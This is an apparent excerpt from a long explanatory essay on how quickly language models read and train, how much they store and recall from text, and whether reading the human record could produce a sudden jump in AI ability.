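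A trained model can also read much faster than it writes, because it can process the tokens of a document in parallel. It runs them all through its first layer, then all through its second, and so on. A layer's calculation for a word on page 300 may use the previous layer's results for page 2, but it doesn't depend on later layers' results for page 2. The number of sequential steps therefore depends mainly on the number of layers, however long the document is.

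The 70-billion-weight model needs 140 billion operations per token for inference, so reading a 140,000-token book takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. An H100 running at full speed could do that in 20 seconds, while a person would need more than seven hours to read the book. Writing a text of the same length at 24 tokens a second would take the model over an hour and a half.

The 20-second figure leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones. In the standard design, this work grows with the square of the document's length. For a whole book it would more than double the total computation, and for much longer texts it dominates, so developers look for designs that make fewer comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts up to a million tokens, about seven books. At that length it needs 27% as much calculation for each new token as the company's previous model, and 10% as much memory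 for stored results.

Seven books are enough for many tasks, but they are a negligible part of the human record. To draw on millions of books, a model has to learn them in training or search them for the few passages it needs.

### The shortest possible training run

More chips could shorten a training run, but only up to a point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, identify two kinds of step that have to happen in sequence. Each layer needs the previous layer's results, and each batch of text needs the weights that the previous batch produced. Their formula for the minimum time is

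time = 4 × layers × delay × (training tokens / tokens per batch).

The 4 is there because each layer requires two matrix multiplications to make predictions and two more to work backwards and calculate the gradients. Each multiplication takes at least about 9 microseconds, including the time for chips to exchange results. With 100 layers, one batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. At 4 million tokens per batch, 15 trillion tokens make 3.75 million batches, so the run takes at least 3.75 hours.

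Training the 70-billion-weight model in 3.75 hours would be almost 600 times faster than a 90-day run, but it would require about 470,000 H100s even if every chip ran at full speed. In practice, the chips would spend much of their time waiting, so the owner would need far more. Keeping them busy would triple the minimum training time to about 11 hours, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect that moving data between chips would usually become a bottleneck before these delays did.

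Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they hardly help. Once the averaged gradient is accurate enough, further reading before the next change is mostly wasted. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

improvement per step = largest possible improvement / (1 + *s*/*b*),

where *b* is the batch size and *s* is the size at which a step achieves half of the largest possible improvement. If *s* is 4 million tokens, a batch of 4 million achieves 50% and a batch of 40 million achieves 91%. Ten times as much reading per step therefore makes each step only 1.8 times as useful. The value of *s* rises as a model improves, so developers can use larger batches later in training. LLM-jp-4's developers doubled the larger model's batch size for the second phase.

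A developer with enough money could therefore process today's training sets in about a day, if a large enough network could move the data. Doing so in minutes would require chips with much shorter delays, models with fewer layers, or a way to learn more from each step.

### What nobody wrote down

Some knowledge is never written down because the people who have it cannot put it into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using published articles alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one, and some failed even with such contact. A machine that had read every article on the subject might have been in the same position as the laboratories that had only the articles.

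Researchers also tend not to write about failures. Annie Franco and colleagues followed 221 social science studies and reported in 2014 that about two thirds of those that found no effect had never been written up. Someone who learns only from publications will think experiments succeed more often than they do, and may repeat mistakes that others have already made.

Much of what people write is restricted. Companies keep their source code and manufacturing methods secret, governments classify weapons research, and hospitals protect patients' records. An AI developer can pay for some of this material, and a company can let a model read its internal files, but no single model is likely to read most of it.

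### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that the largest omission is sensory experience. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out his calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along a million nerve fibres, and LeCun allows 10 bytes a second for each fibre:

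16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 1,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes.

A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, has received 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about one-fiftieth of what the child has taken in. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world rather than through language.

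The figure for the eyes is uncertain. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of each optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less, which is close to LeCun's 10 million bytes. But *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a set of notes that checks his arithmetic, cites an estimate about ten times lower. LeCun has since given a more cautious version. He told a conference in Paris in 2026 that the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual input both come to about 10¹⁴ bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

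A more basic objection is that the amount of raw data received doesn't measure how much is learned. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes. In an experiment that Zheng and Meister discuss, researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, and the kittens' brains adapted to a world where edges ran within about 20 degrees of vertical instead of in all directions. Zheng and Meister calculate that even if the kittens adapted perfectly, they learned only about log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits about the angles of edges from all that visual input.

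The child's total therefore depends almost entirely on what one counts. Villalobos and colleagues, for example, treat a second of video as worth about 30 tokens of text, or 120 bytes. The table compares four ways of counting with a training set of 15 trillion tokens, which takes up about 6 × 10¹³ bytes:

| What counts as visual input | Bytes per second | Total by age four | Compared with the training set |
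|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2024 figure | 20 million | 10¹⁵ | 19 times as much |
| Lower estimate for the optic nerves | 2 million | 10¹⁴ | twice as much |
| 30 tokens per second | 120 | 7 × 10⁹ | 1/9,000 |
| 10 bits per second, as in human behaviour | 1.25 | 7 × 10⁷ | 1/800,000 |

The last row is unfair to the child, because counting only unpredictable content would also shrink the training set, though only eightfold at one bit per character. The model is again far ahead if only words are counted. Frank (2023) estimates that language models receive ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as children do.

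LeCun accepts that video is much more repetitive than text, but considers this an advantage. A system that learns by predicting missing parts of its input needs the parts to be related, and it could learn nothing from random noise, however many bytes it received. This is a good reason to train machines on video, but it also weakens his calculation, because it implies that the number of bytes is a poor guide to how much there is to learn. And children born blind receive none of the visual input he counts, yet they can grow up to reason and understand the physical world well.

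The human record already includes some sensory experience. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so a year's uploads last about as long as the waking hours of 16,000 children from birth to age four, added together. But a child can also drop a cup to see what happens, which a viewer can't do with a recording.

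## How much does a machine learn from what it reads?

A language model learns much less from each page than a person does. It may need to be trained on a fact hundreds of times, in different words, before it can reliably recall it. Developers train it on about a hundred thousand times as much language as a child takes in by early adolescence. Fast reading more than makes up for this where text is plentiful, but a subject covered in only a few books is harder to learn.

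To learn a fact, a model has to do three separate things: store it in its weights, retrieve it when a question calls for it, and combine it with other facts in reasoning. Suppose an encyclopedia article gives the year a university opened. A model that can complete the article's sentence has stored the year. If it can also answer a plain question about the year, it can retrieve it. If it can work out whether that university is older than another, it can combine the year with other facts.

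### How much a network can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies to measure how much language models store, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, nearly all chosen at random. Specifying one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits, and specifying one of 67,200 birth dates takes 16 bits. Each person's details come to about 48 bits, plus a few for the name, however the biography is worded.

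Well-trained networks of many sizes stored about 2 bits per weight. If the facts about one person take 50 bits, a network with 100 million weights could store the facts about roughly four million people. One with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. That comparison is much less certain than the measurement of bits per weight, because nobody has a good way to count the bits of knowledge in a physics textbook.

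Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They calculated how much each network's predictions shortened a description of the strings. If a string takes 1,000 bits to write out, but only 300 with the network's help, the network has stored 700 bits about it. They gave each network more and more strings until the amount it stored stopped rising. One with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, and the networks averaged about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the number of binary digits used for each weight raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

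The number of bits per weight depends on the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method in a different set-up and found about 0.8.

Even the highest of these figures is small compared with a training set. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 60 trillion characters, or about 60 trillion bits at one bit per character. A model with 70 billion weights, at 3.6 bits each, could store 250 billion bits, or 0.4% of that. A model with a trillion weights could store 6%. A language model therefore cannot memorise most of what it reads, and has to rely on patterns that help with many texts. Networks that Morris and colleagues trained on real text memorised individual passages until they had no capacity left. With larger training sets, the networks memorised less about each passage and began to learn more general patterns.

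A model needs space to store facts that follow no pattern, such as the year an institution was founded, because it cannot work them out by reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models with about 1,300 questions of increasing obscurity, many of them about facts of this kind. Among models whose size is public, each tenfold increase in the number of weights added about the same amount to the score, and newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size. On tests of general ability, by contrast, a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023. Better training methods have therefore given models of the same size more skill, but apparently not more facts. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably name both the field and one actual piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

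### How often a model has to meet a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored 2 bits per weight only if each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures to each fact, they stored 1 bit per weight. A statement of the fact in any wording counts as an exposure, so one pass through the web could include a million exposures to the name of the American capital and only one to the name of a village's first schoolteacher.

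Useless text makes this worse. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, networks that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as networks trained without junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, they stored somewhat less than the junk-free networks did after 100. Putting the same marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. The networks learned on their own to prioritize the marked passages.

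*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found the same dependence on repetition in real web text. For each trivia question, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers deleted the relevant ones for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. It did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents.

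They also extended the trend to larger models and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion weights to answer questions about rare facts well. Models have since improved much faster than the trend predicted, without growing anywhere near that large.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) explain part of the improvement by testing storage and retrieval separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test retrieval, they asked four questions about the fact without the article, using two wordings and both directions. A model passed only if it usually got all four right.

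OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But they could not retrieve between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they had to answer immediately. When they could reason first, they failed on 11% to 12%. The table shows how Gemini 3 Pro did on facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages:

| | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
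|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled immediately | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Rarity therefore affected retrieval much more than storage. Reasoning helps even though the questions need no deduction, perhaps as people remember a forgotten name by thinking about where they met the person. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason could use reasoning to recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not immediately recall, and far fewer of those they had not stored.

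The two tests cover different kinds of facts, so these results don't necessarily conflict with Li's. Wikipedia is one of the sources developers are most likely to train on, and other websites copy it widely, so even its least visited pages are well represented in training data compared with the work of a little-cited researcher. Li also counted only correct answers, so some of the facts his models missed may have been in their weights. The models that Calderon and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones probably recall more.

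### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that language models often could not do this. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 different wordings. When the training sentences gave a description and then a name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the sentences gave the name first, it almost never could, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

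Models can fail to recall a fact in reverse because training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but doesn't make A more probable after B. In a test with real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Web pages about Tom Cruise that mention his mother are much more common than pages about her.

Berglund and colleagues found that the model could infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact was in its prompt, but not when it had learned the fact in training.

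One remedy is to train on the text in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, did this by reversing the word order while keeping names intact, which greatly improved results on reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that a small addition to the training data can also work. But these remedies may not produce the single, two-way understanding that people seem to have. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that networks trained with two such methods had stored each direction as a separate entry.

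The problem is much smaller in recent models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning reduced the difference from nine percentage points to two. When models could choose from a list of answers, they did as well on reversed questions as on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the connection but have trouble retrieving it.

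Combining facts is harder still. In 2024 Mikita Balesni and colleagues trained models on pairs of invented facts that appeared in separate documents, such as whom a person had married and where the spouse was born. When asked where the person's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but often succeeded if they first wrote down the spouse's name. A model trained on two books can therefore fail to infer something that depends on both unless it is prompted to write out the steps.

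### What more reading adds

To measure how much a model improves overall as it reads more, which tests of single facts do not show, researchers use the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that predicted perfectly would have a loss of zero.

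In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs. For a model large enough that its size is not the limit, the formula becomes

loss = *E* + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

*D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain after unlimited reading, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. *B* sets the size of the part of the loss that more data can reduce, and β (beta) sets how quickly that part shrinks. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that *E* was 1.69, *B* about 411 and β 0.28.

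Each doubling of the data multiplies the reducible loss, *B*/*D*ᵝ, by 2^(−0.28) ≈ 0.82, removing about 18% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes about twelve times as much data. After 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.084, and another 15 trillion would lower it to 0.069. The total loss would fall from 1.774 to 1.759, or less than 1%.

The constants are uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same runs in 2024 and estimated β at 0.366, which would mean that doubling the data removes 22%. The constants also vary with the kind of text and how it is divided into tokens, and a training set of 15 trillion tokens is far larger than any Hoffmann and colleagues used. But on any of these estimates, each further improvement in prediction takes much more reading than the last.

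A small fall in loss can still mean a large gain in ability, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most of them don't matter to any particular task. Suppose a model learns a fact that affects one token in a million, and the probability it gives to the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by ln 90 ≈ 4.5, so the average falls by 0.0000045, yet the model now answers correctly. Better guesses about punctuation might reduce the average much more. Developers also improve a model's ability to reason and follow instructions after it has learned to predict text, and this need not reduce its loss on web pages.

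### Compared with a child

A child hears or reads roughly 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens, by early adolescence. A training set of 15 trillion tokens is about 113,000 times as large. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, give a lower figure for a 13-year-old, fewer than 100 million tokens.

The model and the child end up knowing different things. No 13-year-old can write in dozens of languages or explain the tax law of several countries. The child has also learned from sight, touch and people who respond to what it says, and began with a brain shaped by evolution. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how efficiently each learns from a sentence, though these differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

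The gap also appears outside text. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players after about a day of playing against itself, as an example of very rapid learning. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell replies that AlphaZero had played far more games than any person could in a lifetime, so it learned no more from each game than a person does.

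The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, tests how far developers can close the gap. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, including children's books, film subtitles and transcripts of speech to children. The organisers, Alex Warstadt and colleagues, reported that the best entry in the first year outscored models trained on trillions of words. The tests mainly covered grammar and basic language understanding. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by moving from simple texts to harder ones, but this mostly failed. In the second year, the winning model learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, and entries that used more computing power generally did better.

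A model can therefore learn grammar from about as much language as a child receives. Some entries reached this result by reading the text many more times than a child could hear it, and the organisers limited later entrants to ten passes. Large models' other abilities, such as answering questions about medicine or writing software, depend on knowledge that 100 million words of text mostly don't contain.

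Computing can also substitute for data in more general training. Konwoo Kim and colleagues asked in 2025 how best to train a model on 200 million tokens with unlimited computing. They reread the text many times, made the usual penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger to keep the model from memorising it, and averaged the predictions of several models trained separately. They estimated that an ordinary training method would need about five times as much data to do as well. That improvement is substantial, but small compared with a gap of about 100,000-fold. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model also rewrites each document in the style of an encyclopedia article, and training mixes the new versions with the originals.

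By a rough calculation, this inefficiency cancels most of the machine's advantage in reading speed. A child who takes in 133 million tokens in 13 years averages 28,000 a day. A model that reads 15 trillion tokens in 90 days averages 167 billion a day, about six million times as many. If the model needs 113,000 times as much text as the child, it finishes only about 50 times sooner, although it also learns a great deal that the child does not.

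Suppose a person needs to read a fact once to learn it and a model needs 1,000 exposures. A training run that reads 365,000 times as fast as an adult would then learn the fact only 365 times as fast. This assumes that the training data states the fact 1,000 times, which it doesn't if the fact appears in only three documents.

### Learning a language from one book

A model does not need repeated exposure to a text if the user puts it in the prompt. The best-known test of how much a model can learn this way is Machine Translation from One Book, which Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesian Papua that is almost absent from the web. Tanzer's team gave models a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 Kalamang-English sentence pairs. The models then had to translate new sentences in both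 directions.

Tanzer and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters they shared with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. One of the researchers, who had learned some Kalamang from the same materials, scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole book in its prompt, translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. This seemed to show that a machine could read a textbook in minutes and use what it learned.

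Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, took the book apart to find out what the model had used. A grammar book contains many example sentences with translations, as well as explanations of how the language works. Aycock and colleagues separated the two and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model. They used a slightly different score, which also takes account of word order:

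| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but they produced about 85% of its benefit for translation into Kalamang and all of it for translation into English. When the examples were set out more clearly, the whole book's lead over the examples alone shrank to 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang. The explanations alone also raised the score, but Aycock and colleagues found that each score could be predicted from how many of the test's words appeared in the prompt. The model seems to have used the book mainly as a dictionary with examples. A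 small translation program trained on the same example sentences translated into Kalamang about as well as Gemini did with the whole book.

This result is tentative because the test has only 100 sentences and a linguist wrote the grammar for other linguists, not for learners. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) also points out that judgments from native speakers are hard to get, so researchers rely on overlap with a reference translation, which may penalise a good translation that uses different words. Grammar did help in a different form. When Aycock and colleagues replaced the explanations with standardised descriptions from the Grambank database of the language's features, such as its usual word order, Gemini became slightly better at telling correct Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

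Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model, and training can improve a model's ability to use reference material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave small models dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for several little-known languages, and rewarded them for good translations. They then tested the models on five unrelated languages, including Kalamang, with similar materials in the prompt. One model's average score rose from 18 to 27. When the same model was instead trained to reproduce correct translations, its score fell to 9, though it did better on the languages it had practised. The reward-trained model had therefore learned something about using reference material that carried over to new languages. These averages do not show whether it had become better at using grammatical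 explanations or only at using examples.

### Studying a text by rewriting it

A model that gets a text through its prompt has to read it again for each task. To put a small collection of texts into a model's weights, developers have to create the exposures that the collection lacks. Yang and colleagues showed one way to do this with 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. They tested Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about these texts. Guessing would score about 25%, and the model scored 39.5% before training on the texts.

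Training Llama 3 on the original texts made it slightly worse, and training it on simple paraphrases soon stopped helping much. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text, then write a passage about how each pair or group of three was related. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as the original texts contained. After training on them twice, Llama 3 scored 56.2%.

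The new passages should contain no facts that were not in the originals. Yang and colleagues suggest that they help by stating connections that the originals leave implicit. If one chapter links A to B and another links B to C, a passage about A and C gives the model a connection that it would not have worked out during training. Llama 3 is also unlikely to have merely picked up what GPT-4 already knew about these texts, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without access to them.

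Llama 3 scored 60.4% when a search program found the relevant passages and put them in its prompt. Training on the rewritten texts therefore gave about 80% of the benefit of search. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found that existing ways of generating these texts fell short of search, even when a much stronger model wrote them. Training on a mixture of generated documents and question-answer pairs did better than search.

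Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model choose how to study. For each document, it first proposes strategies, such as making a timeline, inventing an analogy or testing itself, and then writes new text that follows each one. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about four billion words produced by each of several methods. The first column of scores is for obscure questions that Wikipedia can answer, and the second is for questions about companies' financial reports:

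| How the model studied | Wikipedia questions | Financial reports |
|---|---|---|
| No further study | 7% | 6% |
| Rereading the documents | 16% | 10% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 18% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% | 17% |
| Active Reading, best version | 66% | 27% |
| Documents in the prompt, no further study | 66% | 44% |

Models trained with Active Reading answered the Wikipedia questions about as well as models given the right document in the prompt. They did much worse than those models on the financial reports, where many questions also require calculation or reasoning. Facts stored in the weights again seem harder to reason with than facts in the prompt.

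The method also became less effective with more documents. When Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, the model recalled far fewer of the facts it had learned from the first set. They mostly solved this by letting each training step change the weights more and by mixing in more ordinary web text. They then generated a trillion tokens from six million Wikipedia articles. A model with 8 billion weights trained on this text answered factual questions better than Llama 3.1 405B, which has 50 times as many weights.

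These results bear on an older objection to rapid self-improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) argues that a machine's predictions depend on the accuracy and speed of its calculations, its starting assumptions, and its data. Accuracy and speed have limits, and better data has to come from outside, so a machine cannot become much better at prediction by changing itself alone. But the argument gives little indication of how close a machine already is to the limit. A model that quadruples its score by rewriting documents it already had was previously extracting only a small part of what they contained.

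Rewriting takes time as well as computing. A thousand copies of a model, each writing 50 tokens a second, would need about two and a half hours to rewrite Yang and colleagues' texts. A cluster that processes 1.9 million tokens a second could then go through the rewritten version twice in eight minutes. A person reading 238 words a minute would need about 68 hours to get through the original texts, so the machine is still much faster, though its recall of the texts is imperfect.

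The computing required matters more for large collections. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, so Lin and colleagues generated roughly 170 tokens per original word. At the same ratio, the roughly 130 trillion distinct, usable tokens on the public web would yield about 22,000 trillion, more than a thousand times as many as a typical training set contains today. For now, it is practical to have models study only a small part of the human record this closely.

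## Would reading the human record produce a sudden jump in ability?

Reading the human record could make a machine suddenly more capable if it already understood text well but had read little. Language models instead learned to understand text by reading thousands of lifetimes' worth of it, so they had read most of the easily available text before they could do expert work. Some useful material is still unread, and many possible connections between published findings remain unmade. A machine that learned as much from each page as a person does could also gain far more from the record than today's models have.

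### Understanding first, reading second

Bostrom's content overhang depends on the order of events. In his scenario, as *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, an AI first becomes smart, then quickly reads the whole internet and becomes much more capable.

A shortage of computing power would not delay such a machine for long. An H100 running a 70-billion-weight model reads 7,000 tokens a second, or a book every 20 seconds, as calculated earlier. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at full speed could read the roughly 130 trillion distinct, usable tokens on the public web in about two days and train on them in about a week. It is harder to explain how anyone would come to have a machine that could understand the web but had not yet read it.

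### Lenat and Feigenbaum's three stages

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, the computer scientists Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) proposed to build such a machine. They argued that a program's ability comes mainly from specific knowledge, and much less from clever methods of reasoning. Their best example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. The atoms in one chemical formula could be joined in nearly 43 million ways. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduced this to 14.7 million, and further chemical knowledge reduced it to about 1.07 million. Rules of thumb for interpreting one more kind of measurement left a single candidate. Without this knowledge, a computer would have had to search 43 million times as fast to finish in the same time.

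Lenat had also written two programs, AM and Eurisko, that made discoveries by themselves. AM started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb. Both programs eventually stalled, and Lenat concluded that they had started with too little knowledge. A learner understands new things by relating them to what it already knows, so it learns slowly when it knows almost nothing.

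Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed three stages. People would first enter a broad base of common knowledge by hand, including facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that water flows downhill. Once the machine had enough of this knowledge, it would learn faster by reading than by having people enter facts. When it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would have to do its own research to learn more.

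Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that the first stage would need fewer than a million entries, each describing one concept. One of their sources was the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who assumed that people form four lasting memories an hour. Over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to age 21, that makes 800,000 memories. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the work would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade.

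They also expected knowledge to have diminishing returns. In many narrow jobs, a program needed only 50 to 1,000 rules to become competent, and about as many again to approach the best experts. Beyond that, extra facts about the subject would seldom matter. If this is right, a machine that read everything would soon reach expert level in each field and then improve more slowly, though it would be an expert in far more fields than any person.

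### What became of Cyc

Lenat had begun the first stage in 1984 with a project called Cyc. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) reported that Cyc had about half a million entries. He expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. He thought that around then it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly by itself and from online texts, and he half-jokingly gave the date as 1 September 1994.

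Cyc never made that transition. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the project eventually collected about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That was four times the money and ten times the labour estimated in 1987. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use, but its customers were buying a database that people had written. In 2023, the year Lenat died, he and Marcus proposed in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that language models be combined with a system like Cyc, which can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact.

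Cyc's failure doesn't refute Lenat's view that knowledge makes learning easier. Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which small models trained on less text do badly. Lenat's mistake was to think that a machine couldn't begin by learning. He and Feigenbaum wrote that people would have to build its initial stock of knowledge one piece at a time. Language models start with random weights and get their basic knowledge of the world from the same text as everything else they learn. They also have much more to learn from, since a training set of 15 trillion tokens contains half a million tokens for every assertion in Cyc.

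### Content or design?

Robin Hanson thought Lenat's approach was promising, and Yudkowsky thought it was worthless. They argued about it in 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts, later published in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The dispute over Cyc was part of a larger one about whether a mind's power comes mainly from what it contains or from how it is designed. If content matters most, a new AI has a great deal to acquire and one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world, whereas a few insights might be enough for one machine to do so if design matters most.

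Hanson imagined a group of people with better brains living isolated in a forest. He thought ordinary people would still outcompete them, because ordinary people have a vast stock of inherited knowledge and methods. Yudkowsky compared humans with other animals. Some species had been refining their ways of life for millions of years longer than humans, yet humans overtook them because human brains have a better design.

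Hanson and Yudkowsky could both be right. Hanson compares people who have inherited different amounts of culture, while Yudkowsky compares brains that can build up a culture with brains that can't. A mind may need both a good design and a lot of content, in which case showing that one matters does not show that the other is unimportant.

Yudkowsky also proposed testing Cyc by replacing every English name in the program with a meaningless label and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before. He thought Cyc would be left with a little arithmetic and logic, because nothing in it connected the word "engineer" to real engineers. Language models pass one version of this test. They receive every token as an arbitrary number, so shuffling the numbers before training would not change what they learned. They learn what "engineer" means from how people use it in millions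 of sentences.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) compares the two men's predictions with what had happened since. It concludes that Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc. It finds the predictions about whether content or design matters more too vague to declare a winner, but leans slightly towards Hanson if language models are the path to general AI. Some evidence supports Hanson: the most general systems were trained on a large part of what people have written, and Google's report on its PaLM 2 model credits more people for work on data than on architecture. But Hanson also expected machines to be able to use Cyc's orderly database well before they could use ordinary writing, and the opposite happened.

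### Why would a machine that can read have read so little?

A participant in the 2014 reading group challenged Bostrom's scenario by asking why anyone would have a human-level machine that could read extremely fast but hadn't already read most of the internet while learning to read. Developers use whatever improves their systems, and they can start feeding a machine text before it reaches human level. The participant made a similar argument that Bostrom's easy hardware gains would be huge if an AI suddenly appeared at human level, but that its developers would probably have used most of them to get it there.

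Someone replied that the ability to use text might arrive all at once. Perhaps a machine below human level can't read at all, whatever its developers give it, until one of them finds the right design. The same person then pointed out that this reply explains a sudden jump in ability by assuming an earlier one, which also needs an explanation.

The history of language models mostly supports the original objection. The table shows how much text several models were trained on and how they scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to physics. Random guessing would score 25%, and "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the exam, estimates that experts in each subject would score about 90%.

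| Model | Year | Training tokens | Reading lifetimes | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 300 billion | 90 | 44% |
| LLaMA | 2023 | 1.4 trillion | 420 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 4,700 | 85% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | 10,800 | 88% |

GPT-3 had read far more than any person ever will, yet it scored less than halfway between guessing and expert level. The models also differed in size and design, so reading doesn't explain all of the improvement, and none of them had expert knowledge before reading the web.

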